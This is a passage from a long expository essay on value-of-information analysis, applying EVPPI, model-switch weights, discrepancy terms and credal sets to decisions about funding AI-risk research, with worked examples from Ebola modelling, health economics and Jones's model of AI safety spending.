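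Only part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is good news, because some of the probability moves to other disasters that happen before AI can cause one.

The risk in Froolow's model also depends on when AI arrives. It roughly halves if AI arrives in 2070 instead of 2024, because researchers have longer to solve alignment. Each year of delay raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though Froolow doubts that the model is sophisticated enough to support that figure. A model without dates would leave out the benefit of a programme that delayed AI to allow more safety research. The form of a model therefore affects which options it can compare, as well as how large the risk looks.

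Froolow acknowledges several weaknesses in his model. It treats alignment as solved in a single step, though progress might come in stages. It assumes that alignment research is mainly short of time, though it could be shorter of money or expertise. It also leaves out how governments might speed up or slow down research as the danger became clearer. Carlsmith's model is too abstract to have these faults. The survey was also flawed, because it did not limit its questions to catastrophes before 2070 and Froolow assumed that anyone who gave no date for alignment thought it was impossible.

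### Catastrophe as the default

Nate Soares's version of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe happens unless several things go right, changes the form more radically. Soares gives no probabilities for the separate conditions, but invented ones show how much the framing can matter. If there are six conditions and each has a 60% chance, the risk is about 5% when catastrophe requires all six and about 95% when survival does. Someone who gives a middling probability to every condition on a long list will find the outcome that requires them all unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

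The two forms also differ in what a safety programme can achieve. Making any one step impossible removes the whole risk in Carlsmith's model, while solving one problem in Soares's leaves all the others. If survival requires four conditions with an 80% chance each, its probability is 41%, and guaranteeing one condition raises that only to 51%. A funder considering such a guarantee would have reason to study the other three conditions first, because the guarantee doesn't help if any of them fails.

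### Making the choice of model an input

Modellers who have several plausible forms usually run each one and report the results side by side. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* notes that in health economics these alternatives normally come "with no formal indication of their relative plausibility", so the decision-maker has to guess how much attention each deserves. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* instead expands the model to include parameters that cover the possible structural choices. The simplest is a switch that selects one model or another. Once the analyst gives each setting a probability, the switch has an EVPPI like any other input.

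Suppose the funder in the three-input example takes seriously a rival model in which the programme still costs 1 but achieves nothing, perhaps because the dangerous systems come from developers who ignore it. The table gives illustrative EVPPIs for different weights, where the weight is the funder's probability that the rival model is right.

| Weight on the rival model | Which model holds | T, timing | A, ability | E, effectiveness |
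|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.7 | 0.195 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.5, the programme's expected net benefit is −0.175, so the funder declines. If she learned that the original model holds, she would fund the programme and gain 0.65 on average. The original model has a one-half chance of holding, so learning which model holds is worth 0.325, the same as learning T. At a weight of 0.7, learning which model holds is worth 0.195, and learning any other input is worth nothing. Even if she knew that AI would arrive within ten years, the programme's expected benefit would be 0.3 × 3.3 = 0.99, just short of its cost.

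Those zeros could change. If she found out that the original model holds, learning T would again be worth 0.50. At a weight of 0.7, learning the model and T together is worth 0.345, so a funder with doubts this strong should study the form of the model first and consider a timelines study only if the original model holds. At a weight of 0.2, the form of the model is the least valuable of the four things to study.

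Some rival models are not worth investigating, however much weight they are given. If the rival doubled the risk in every case without changing the programme's effectiveness, the funder would pay for the programme under both models, so learning which one holds would be worth nothing. Froolow's two estimates would also both support paying for a programme that removes a fixed share of the risk and breaks even at a risk of 3%. If it broke even at 8%, the two estimates would lead to different choices.

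The weights are hard to justify. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, explain that Bayes' rule is guaranteed to move all the weight to the true model as data accumulate only if that model is on the list. Their more basic objection is that health economists almost never observe what their models predict, the total cost and health effect of each option over many years. AI risk modellers are in the same position, since nobody has observed the catastrophe. The weights therefore have to come from judgement, and in the table a change from 0.5 to 0.7 is enough to remove all the value of studying timelines.

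### What 37 Ebola models agreed on

Researchers treated the choice of model as an input in a real case, the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Published projections of case numbers differed widely, which caused intense public debate. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) asked in *Essential information* whether these differences mattered for controlling the disease. They rebuilt 37 of the published models in a common simulation and used each to compare five measures: reducing transmission in the community, in hospitals or at funerals; sending more patients to hospital; and lowering the death rate among patients.

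Every simulation started with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the projected number of cases ranged from 184 to 9,887. Li and colleagues assumed that each measure changed the relevant quantity by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best measure in 22 models and among the best two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community was best in 10 and among the best two in 33. The same measure could be best even in models whose projected case numbers differed by a factor of 50.

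Li and colleagues gave the models equal weights and found that learning which one was right would reduce the expected number of cases by 11%. They then grouped the models in two ways and calculated the value of learning only which group was right, which is an EVPPI measured in cases. Grouping by structure, according to whether a model had separate stages for hospital patients and for funerals, gave 82% of the full value. Grouping by the projected size of the epidemic gave only 12%, so answering the question that dominated public discussion would have helped little in choosing a response.

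The value of learning the structure may be partly an artefact of how Li and colleagues estimated the effect of safer burials. A model without a funeral stage has no funeral transmission to reduce, so they took the average effect from the eight most detailed models and applied it to overall transmission. Judging from the published counts, 21 of the 22 models without a funeral stage favoured safer burials, but only one of the 15 with that stage did. The researchers acknowledge that this method could explain the difference between structures.

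Weighting every model equally is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it favors the structure researchers have published most often. Seventeen of the 37 models had neither a hospital nor a funeral stage, so this simplest structure got 46% of the weight. AI risk models could easily have the same problem. If ten of them copy Carlsmith's structure and one uses a race, equal weights would give the race only 9%.

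The calculation also left out how well each measure works in practice, which could reverse the choice. If community measures cut transmission by 50% while the others stayed at 30%, the community measures would be best in 32 of the 37 models. Effectiveness might therefore have deserved more study than the structure of the model, and so might the cost of each measure, which the comparison ignored. The study's only objective was to minimize cases, although minimizing deaths led to the same recommendations.

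### A term for what the model leaves out

Building 37 models is a lot of work, and they may all omit the same thing. An alternative is to keep a single model and add an explicit allowance for its errors. Statisticians call the gap between a model and reality its discrepancy. According to *Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making*, discrepancy covers every source of mismatch, and uncertainty about the model's assumptions is one part of it. Strong and colleagues write

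$$Z = f(X) + \delta$$

where *Z* is the true quantity, *f*(*X*) is what the model would give if all its inputs had their true values, and δ is the discrepancy.

Few people could say how wrong a whole model is likely to be, so Strong and colleagues break it into small calculations and ask whether each would give the right answer given the right inputs. If one might not, they add a discrepancy term at that point and choose a probability distribution for it.

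Strong and colleagues tried this on a model that advisers to the British health service had used to decide whether doctors should prescribe exercise. They added 48 discrepancy terms to a simplified version with 24 uncertain inputs. Each term had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 5% of the quantity it corrected. The average net benefit stayed at £247 per person, but the 95% interval widened from between −£315 and £1,002 to between −£886 and £1,444. The probability that the prescription was worth its cost fell from 77% to 66%.

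The method also identified the weakest part of the model. Eight of the 48 discrepancy terms mattered, all in the calculation of how many people would develop each disease. The original model assumed that people who kept up their exercise would do so indefinitely. When Strong and colleagues assumed instead that the number still exercising would fall each year, the average net benefit dropped to £71. Because the discrepancy terms averaged zero, they did not indicate that correcting this assumption would remove most of the benefit.

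In his doctoral thesis, *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models* (2012), Strong calculates each discrepancy term's EVPPI as well as its share of the variance. A high EVPPI marks a part of the model worth rebuilding. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) treats the value of learning all the terms together as a loose upper limit on what a better model could be worth. A modeller with a limited budget could compare that limit with the cost of improving the model.

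Someone must still judge how large the omissions might be, and the answer can depend almost entirely on that judgement. In the three-input example without the rival model, suppose that an omitted factor would raise or lower the programme's net benefit by *s*, with equal probability. The expected net benefit stays at 0.65, and T, A and E keep their old values.

| Size of the omission, *s* | EVPPI of the discrepancy |
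|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.175 |
| 1.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.675 |

If the omission is 0.5, the programme is worth funding either way, so there is no point in looking for the error. If it is 2, finding the error is worth more than learning T. Strong and colleagues chose their figure of 5% by informally judging what was plausible. When they halved or doubled it for different groups of terms, in 81 combinations, errors in the same part of the model always mattered most. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether 5% was the right size.

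This method would be much harder to apply to an AI risk model. In the exercise model, the discrepancies were small corrections to quantities that researchers understand fairly well, such as the cost of treating a stroke. In the example above, moving from Carlsmith's form to Soares's could change the risk from 5% to 95%, which is too large a change to represent as a 5% error in one of the steps.

### When the evidence permits many distributions

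Weights and discrepancy terms both require the analyst to settle on a single probability distribution. A credal set avoids this by including every distribution that the evidence permits. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of two defensible reviews that disagree about the same evidence.

A credal set gives no single ranking of the options and no single EVPPI. Iskandar separates two questions an analyst could ask instead. One is how much the ordinary EVPPI varies across the set, which the analyst answers by calculating it for each permitted distribution *P* and reporting the lowest and highest values.

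The other is how much the information is worth to someone who follows a stated rule for acting when probabilities are imprecise. Iskandar mainly uses a cautious rule called Γ-maximin, which scores each option by its expected net benefit under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the option with the highest score. The value of learning *X*ᵢ under this rule is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left\{NB_{\pi(X_i)}(X)\right\} - \max_d\,\min_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left\{NB_d(X)\right\}$$

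where π is a plan that specifies an option for each value the research might reveal.

Suppose the funder in the three-input example will say only that the weight on the rival model is between 0.2 and 0.7. The EVPPI of T then ranges from 0 to 0.50, while the value of learning which model holds ranges from 0.195 to 0.39. If each study cost 0.15, research on the form of the model would be worth the cost at every weight in that range, but research on timing would be worth it only at some. Under the cautious rule, learning which model holds is worth 0.195 and learning T is worth nothing, so the funder can choose between the two studies without settling on an exact weight.

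In that example the cautious values equal the lowest ordinary ones, but Iskandar shows that a cautious value can also lie above the whole range. Suppose a decision-maker has two options and there are two states of the world. Each option gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other, and the probability of either state could be anything from 0 to 1. Perfect information is worth at most 1 under any single distribution. But a cautious decision-maker without information faces a worst case of losing 1 whichever option she picks, and with information she is sure of gaining 1, so she values the information at 2. If she can toss a coin between the options, she can guarantee an average of zero without information, and its value falls to 1.

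Iskandar also works through a decision about a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Different sources for the drug's effect, the baseline risk and the death rate give 12 distributions. Under the one an analyst might naturally choose, perfect information is worth £329 per patient. Across all 12, its value ranges from £84 to £514, and the better treatment also changes. If research is worthwhile only when perfect information is worth at least £50 per patient, every distribution supports it. If the threshold is £250, an analyst who relied on the £329 figure alone would clearly favour research, but the full set of distributions does not justify that conclusion. Under the cautious rule, the value is £189.

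Iskandar proves that under this cautious rule, information never has negative value as long as the decision-maker is free to ignore what she learns. If she has to take a different action for each result, the value can be negative. That could happen to a developer whose own rules tied each test result to a particular action.

When modellers can defend a set of weights, Iskandar recommends averaging the models and calculating an ordinary EVPPI. Credal sets are for cases where any weights would give a false impression of precision.

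### Why checking the extremes is not enough

EVPPI can fall outside the range between its values for the most optimistic and the most pessimistic distributions, even when the true distribution lies between those two. Iskandar gives a counterexample that shows this. In it, a programme's net benefit depends on the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and declining the programme always gives 0.

| | Second answer is no | Second answer is yes |
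|---|---|---|
| First answer is no | 1 | −2 |
| First answer is yes | 3 | −1 |

Research can settle the first question, and both answers to it are equally likely. It cannot settle the second. Let *t* be the probability that the second answer is yes, whatever the first turns out to be. The EVPPI of the first question is

$$\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-3t)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,3-4t)-\max\left(0,\,2-\tfrac72 t\right)$$

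The first answer is worth nothing to a funder if *t* is 0 or 1. When *t* is 0, the programme gains either 1 or 3, so she would pay whatever the answer. When *t* is 1, it loses either 2 or 1, so she would always decline. If *t* is 4/7, the programme's average is −5/7 when the first answer is no and 5/7 when it is yes. Without research, paying and declining are equally good. With research, she pays only after a yes and gains 5/7 half the time, so the EVPPI is 5/14, or about 0.36.

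An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree, for different reasons, that a study is worthless, while someone who took both seriously would find it valuable. For the same reason, calculating EVPPI separately with each expert's numbers from a survey can miss the value of research to a funder who is unsure which expert to believe.

If, before the research, the same option is best under every permitted distribution, the highest EVPPI occurs at one of the distributions from which the set is built, so checking those is enough to find it. The lowest EVPPI may still occur at a distribution between them.

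The analyst must also judge whether the mixtures belong in the set. In the chemotherapy example, the highest value of perfect information under any of the 12 original distributions is £349. The £514 figure comes from a mixture of two of them, under which the two treatments are equally good. An analyst who thinks that one of the 12 must be right, and that no mixture of them represents anyone's reasonable belief, should report £349 as the upper end.

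### Extinction estimates as a credal set

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk are an obvious candidate for a credal set. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%.

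To see what each range would mean for a decision, suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 and that a programme costing 1 would halve that loss. The programme breaks even at a risk of 2%. The last column gives the value of knowing for certain whether a catastrophe would happen without the programme, which is an upper limit on the value of any research into that question.

| Estimates permitted | Best choice | Value of knowing |
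|---|---|---|
| Researchers: 0% to 70% | Depends on the estimate | 0 to 0.98 |
| Language models: 3.5% to 15.8% | Pay | 0.84 to 0.97 |

We can conclude almost nothing from the researchers' range, while the language models' range makes the choice clear and nearly fixes the limit on the value of research. But the models' agreement is poor evidence that the true range is so narrow. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, and the choices developers made in aligning them. Of the explanations the models gave, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Treating their 241 similar answers as independent opinions would repeat the mistake of counting every copy of Carlsmith's model separately.

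More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but no higher. Kauk notes that the closer agreement could come from better self-knowledge or from more shared training data. SaferAI's simulated cybersecurity experts also tended to give narrow ranges. A funder who used either set of estimates to define a credal set would underestimate how much she doesn't know.

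The researchers' range has its own problems as a credal set. Survey answers ran from 0% to 100%, and there is no evidential reason to use the middle 90% of them rather than some other share. Some respondents may have thought about the question for only a few seconds. A range of people's beliefs could be wider than the evidence supports, or it could omit possibilities that nobody considered.

When the range is this wide, the cautious rule's recommendation also depends on how the funder scores outcomes. If she scores the programme by how much better it is than doing nothing, the least favourable estimate is 0%, at which she wastes 1, so she declines. If she scores both options by their total losses, the least favourable estimate is 70%, at which doing nothing loses 70 and paying loses 36, so she pays. An expected-value calculation would give the same answer with either score. So would minimax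 regret, another rule Iskandar discusses, which compares each option with the best one under each distribution. The largest regret is 1 from paying and 34 from declining, so under this rule she pays. Iskandar advises choosing the rule before seeing the results, and a funder would have to choose the scoring method then too.

### If no list of models is complete

A model switch, a discrepancy term and a credal set can each represent only what somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that this is the central difficulty with AI risk. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Medical regulators can usually list what might go wrong with a new drug, because liver damage looks much the same whatever caused it, but analysts of advanced AI cannot list all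 the events they would like to assign probabilities to.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group should regularly write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The process would let analysts include previously unimagined events in a decision model, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that some events will always go unimagined.

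A result from Iskandar helps show how much an incomplete list could matter. Suppose the three-input model has probability ε of being wrong in some unknown way, but the programme's net benefit still lies between −1 and 9, as it does in the model. The EVPI can then change by at most 9ε. If ε is 1%, the EVPI of 0.60 is right to within 0.09. If ε is 10%, the possible error is 0.90, which is larger than the EVPI itself. This limit does not apply if the omitted possibility involves larger stakes than anything in the model.

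A result that very different models agree on is more likely to hold up than any single value. The Ebola models ranked the same two measures near the top even though their projections differed hugely, but they may have agreed partly because they filled gaps with the same estimates. Similarly, the case for researching a question is more durable if the research remains worth its cost across models that share few assumptions. In the three-input example with weights from 0.2 to 0.7, this was true of finding out whether the programme has any effect.

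An EVPPI of zero is much less durable. An overlooked possibility can lower the value of a study only to zero, but can raise that value without limit if the stakes are high enough. An analyst who finds an EVPPI of zero for an input in one model has good reason to put the input aside for now, but should recalculate when somebody proposes a new form of the model. With the regression method, this takes little extra computation once the new model is running.

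The value of looking for new forms is harder to calculate, because nobody can assign payoffs to a model that does not exist yet. But the search can require few resources. Froolow used an existing survey, a spreadsheet and an idea others had already published, and his estimate of the risk fell by a third.

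## When the payoffs are disputed

Two funders can agree on every probability in a risk model and still rank research differently if they value the outcomes differently. How bad an AI catastrophe would be depends on the value of a life, on how much people who do not yet exist should count, and on whether human extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Barrett ranked measures by risk reduction per dollar, which avoided these questions, but a funder deciding how much to spend has to answer them.

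### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US agencies already put on a life, about $10 million. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a representative person who has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on AI safety and consumes the rest. After *H* years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximize

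$$u(y-x) + \{1-\delta(x)\}\,\beta V$$

where *u* is wellbeing from consumption now, *V* is wellbeing over the rest of life, and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done as consumption. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending as follows:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x} \qquad\qquad \alpha = -H\ln(1-\xi)$$

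Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

| Input | Central value | Range simulated | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% | Empirical |
| Share that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% | Empirical |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 50% | 0–99% | Empirical |
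| Years until the danger, *H* | 10 | 5–20 | Empirical |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | Mostly a value judgement |
| Weight on future generations | None | None, or one generation | Value judgement |

Economists infer the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, so the value is partly empirical, but applying it to the death of everyone at once is a judgement. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari asks whether extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

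With the central values, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The figure falls to 8.3% if either the risk or the value of a life is halved. It rises to 29.5% if society also counts one future generation the size of today's population, with each future life worth twice the remaining life of a typical adult today. In 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

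These recommendations look far too high on the model's own assumptions. Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000 per person. The calculation includes all *H* years of spending when it works out how far the risk falls, but only one year's lost consumption when it works out the cost, which seems to be why the recommendations are so high. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, repeats the average of just over 8%.

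If the cost is counted in every year, spending is worthwhile only when the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety:

$$-\ln(1-\xi)\;\varphi\,\delta_0\,\frac{\beta V}{u'(y)} > 1$$

where the last fraction is the discounted value of survival in years of income, about 122 with Jones's central inputs. The first dollar then buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. A rough recalculation of the simulations puts the share that favour spending nothing at about 85%. Jones's case for large spending is much stronger if the risk is higher. At 5%, the lower of the median estimates he cites from a survey of AI researchers, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future people.

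### Which findings would matter under each judgement

The corrected condition shows which discoveries would change the decision about whether to spend anything. The table illustrates this by varying each empirical input in turn while holding the others at their central values.

| Value judgement | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Change of risk needed to reverse it | Change of removable share needed | Change of effectiveness needed |
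|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life is worth $5 million | 0 | Above 4.7% | None is enough | Above 96% |
| A life is worth $10 million | 0 | Above 2.4% | None is enough | Above 81% |
| $10 million, plus one future generation | 4.9 | Below 0.64% | Below 32% | Below 36% |
| $10 million, plus ten future generations | 27 | Below 0.09% | Below 4% | Below 6% |

Someone who counts only people alive today would spend nothing, unless the risk proved higher or spending much more effective than expected. Someone who counts ten future generations would stop spending only if the risk was tiny or money nearly useless. Under Jones's ranges, each of the three inputs has about a one in three chance of being low enough to reverse the decision to spend for someone who counts one future generation. Averaging over the whole range of effectiveness, instead of using its central value, would lower the thresholds for the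 other two inputs by about a quarter.

Under each of these four judgements, the decision is the same for any date of the danger within Jones's range of 5 to 20 years, but the best amount to spend changes. With one future generation counted, it is about 10% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 1.5% if it is twenty years away. Because spending can be adjusted by any amount, almost any finding has some value to a society that is already spending, though the gain from a small adjustment is usually small.

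The last row helps explain an objection to relying on future generations. Longtermists, who give great weight to the long-term future, argue that it justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, reply that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do. That could be true even where optimal spending is zero in the corrected version of Jones's model, because his curve gives the first $100 billion almost the same effect per dollar as the next and so leaves out the possibility of a few cheap and unusually effective measures.

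Lashkari also doubts that society can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. If safety measures slow AI down, their cost includes the lost benefits from AI, and people also disagree about what those benefits are worth.

### Changing the loss in the three-input example

The three-input example shows the same pattern more simply. The programme still costs 1, but the loss from a catastrophe varies.

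| Loss from a catastrophe | Choice now | T, timing | A, ability | E, effectiveness | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 40 | Decline | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| 60.6 | Either | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 100 | Pay | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
| 200 | Pay | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.575 |
| 1,000 | Pay | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A funder who puts the loss at 20 would pay nothing to learn A, whether systems will cross the dangerous threshold, because even a yes would leave the programme's expected benefit at 0.6, below its cost. A funder who puts the loss at 1,000 would also pay nothing, because even a no would leave the expected benefit at 3, above its cost. A funder who puts the loss at 100 would pay for the programme after a yes but not after a no, so she values the answer at 0.35. Like disputed probabilities, disputed payoffs can therefore lead funders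 at both extremes to reject research that someone between them would fund.

Timing is an exception because the programme is wasted if AI does not arrive, however bad a catastrophe would be. This assumes the answer about timing is certain. If a reassuring answer still left more than a 3% chance of arrival, the alarmed funder would pay for the programme anyway, and learning T would be worth nothing to her either.

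A larger estimated loss doesn't always make research less valuable. Suppose the weak version of the programme would raise the risk by 10% instead of lowering it by 10%. Learning E would then be worth 0.775 at a loss of 100 and 3.25 at a loss of 1,000. When an option can do harm, people who estimate a larger loss have more to gain from checking it.

### Plotting the value against the disputed number

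Health economists have long faced disagreement about what a year of healthy life is worth, and they usually plot the value of information against that price. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using BCEA*, a chapter on software for such analyses, notes that NICE, which advises Britain's health service on treatments, considers a range of prices instead of a single one. In the chapter's influenza vaccination example, the EVPI curve peaks at the break-even price, falls, and then rises again. The second rise implies that vaccination can backfire, like the safety programme, by leading to worse health in some of the simulations. In an example about helping people to stop smoking, the best option changes twice as the price of health rises, so the EVPI curve bends at two break-even points.

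A curve lets each reader find their own judgement of the loss on the horizontal axis. It also shows where disagreement about the loss doesn't change the value of research. In the three-input example, learning the timing is worth 0.50 at every loss above 60.6, so readers who all put the loss above that figure can agree on what a timelines study is worth, even if their estimates of the loss differ.

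The extra computation is small. The BCEA software runs one set of regressions for costs and another for health effects, then combines the results at each of 501 prices. An AI risk modeller could do the same with the cost of each option and how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe. In Jones's model, the value of a life and the weight on future generations both enter through the value of survival, so one curve would cover both disputes. If people also disagreed about how to value the benefits of faster AI, the modeller would need a surface instead of a curve.

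The vertical axis needs a unit as well. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information*, another tool for these calculations, plots EVPI both in money and in health effects. The two curves can have different shapes. Learning T is worth 0.50 in money whether the loss is 100 or 1,000, but its value in catastrophes averted is ten times smaller at the higher loss. Research budgets are in money, so the money curve is usually the right one to compare with the price of a study.

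A curve doesn't determine which point on it to use. If the parties have separate budgets, each can act on its own value, but a government with one research budget needs another way to decide.

### Research that every party would fund

One option is to rank the inputs separately for each party and fund research on those that rank high for all of them. No single input does so for the funders who put the loss at 20, 100 and 1,000, because the indifferent funder values all three inputs at zero, but pairs of inputs do better.

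| Learned together | Loss of 20 | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T and E | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and E | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

Every party ranks research on timing and ability together first or tied for first. Such research is the easiest to defend in public, since nobody has to give up their values to support it. But requiring everyone to agree gives the least interested party a veto. If the joint study cost 0.10, the indifferent funder would reject it, even though the other two value it at five or six times its price. The parties could solve this by each contributing up to what the study is worth to them.

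Looking only for agreement can also miss the research that matters most to a compromise. Suppose a government gives the alarmed view a weight of about 8% and the indifferent view the rest, which makes the average loss 100. The government funds the programme, and learning A is worth 0.35 to it, although learning A is worth nothing under either view alone.

### Weighting the parties

The result of weighting therefore depends on what the government averages. It gets zero if it averages the parties' own EVPPIs for A, but 0.35 if it averages their payoffs and then calculates the EVPPI. Averaging the EVPPIs is right when each party will make its own decision after seeing the results. When the parties share one decision, only averaging the payoffs first captures how the research could change that decision.

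A weight of just over 4% on the alarmed view is enough to make the programme worth buying, because a loss of 1,000 dominates the average. With equal weights, the average loss is 510, the programme has an expected net benefit of 7.4, and neither A nor E is worth anything. Both the policy and the choice of research therefore depend on the weights, and evidence about AI will not show whether 4%, 8% or 50% is fair. A government could set the weights by a vote or a negotiated rule, ideally before anyone calculates how the weights would affect the choice of studies.

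### Treating the right value as something to learn

A single funder who is unsure how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe can treat that loss as another uncertain input. Suppose she gives equal probability to 20 and 1,000. She intends to pay for the programme. If she learned that the right figure was 20, she would decline and avoid an expected loss of 0.67, so settling the dispute is worth half that, or 0.335, to her. Learning T is still worth 0.50, so timing is the better subject for research if both answers are equally easy to get.

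In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach in general. They use "moral information" for anything that should change a person's beliefs about a basic moral question, including arguments and experiences. In their main example, the leader of a foundation can spend $10 million on malaria prevention, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or on a campaign against cages, which would improve a year of life for 380 million hens. She is 99% sure that the improvement for hens has no moral value, but thinks there is a 1% chance that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign's expected value is therefore equivalent to 38,000 healthy human years, so she chooses malaria prevention.

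If she learned that the hens matter, she would switch and gain the equivalent of 3.7 million human years. If the probability of learning this is 1%, the answer is worth 37,000 years, which malaria prevention could provide for $3.7 million. This result depends heavily on invented probabilities, but it shows that moral research could deserve a large share of a budget.

No argument will settle such a question for certain, so MacAskill and colleagues also estimate the value of imperfect information. If philosophical argument gives the right answer 90% of the time, studying the question is worth about $2.3 million to the foundation. That value falls to about $300,000 at 75% and to nothing at 70%.

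One objection is that a person who changes her moral views after reading philosophy may be overconfident, first in one view and then in another. If so, her past changes of mind would be poor evidence that more study would improve her decisions. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often put too much trust in new moral arguments. They reply that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should, as do self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. They add that study exposes people to more arguments.

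That reply gives a reason to expect some benefit from study, but it doesn't show how reliable moral argument is, and when the stakes are high, an argument can need to be very reliable to change a decision. The funder who is torn between 20 and 1,000 would decline the programme only if her estimate of the average loss fell below 60.6. For an argument for 20 to lower her estimate that much, it would have to come from a source that is right about 96% of the time. A less reliable source is worth nothing to her, although perfect moral information is worth 0.335. Research on timing has to meet a similar standard, but forecasters can check some of their methods against events.

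### When two views share no scale

The figure of 0.335 also depends on the funder being able to compare the two views on one scale. Each view by itself gives only a ratio. On one view, a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as spending 1 on the programme, and on the other it is 1,000 times as bad. To average the two views, she needs to know what has the same value on both.

MacAskill and colleagues make this point about animals. Somebody who thinks humans count 10,000 times as much as animals might wonder whether the two count equally. She could be wondering whether animals matter 10,000 times more than she had thought, or whether humans matter 10,000 times less. MacAskill and colleagues consider both comparisons permissible, but the two can lead to opposite decisions about eating meat. The foundation example avoids the problem by assuming that a year of healthy human life has the same value on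 both views.

The funder's dispute has the same ambiguity. In the calculation above, the programme's cost is equally bad on both views, and the catastrophe is 50 times worse on the alarmed view. She could instead treat the catastrophe as equally bad on both, at 20, and the cost as 50 times less important on the alarmed view. The average cost is then 0.51 and the average benefit 0.33, so she declines.

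If there is no good way to compare the scales, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which rescales the views so that each one's scores have the same variance across the options. With only two options, both views then have equally strong preferences, and equal probabilities produce a tie. The table compares the results, but each row uses its own unit, so only the order within a row is meaningful.

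| What the two views share | Choice now | Value of settling the dispute | Value of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The badness of the cost | Pay | 0.335 | 0.50 |
| The badness of a catastrophe | Decline | 0.155 | 0.075 |
| The variance of their scores | Tie | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Timing ranks first in one row, and the moral question ranks first in the other two. A funder should therefore treat the disputed value as an input only if she can defend how she compares the views. If the views disagree about how much money to give up for a life, she can reasonably hold the cost in dollars constant. It is harder to say what to hold constant when one view counts only present people and the other counts all future people. In that case the curve is safer, because it doesn't require comparing the views.

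### When information does harm

An ordinary EVPPI is never negative, but information can do harm if other people react to it, or if the funder does not maximize expected net benefit.

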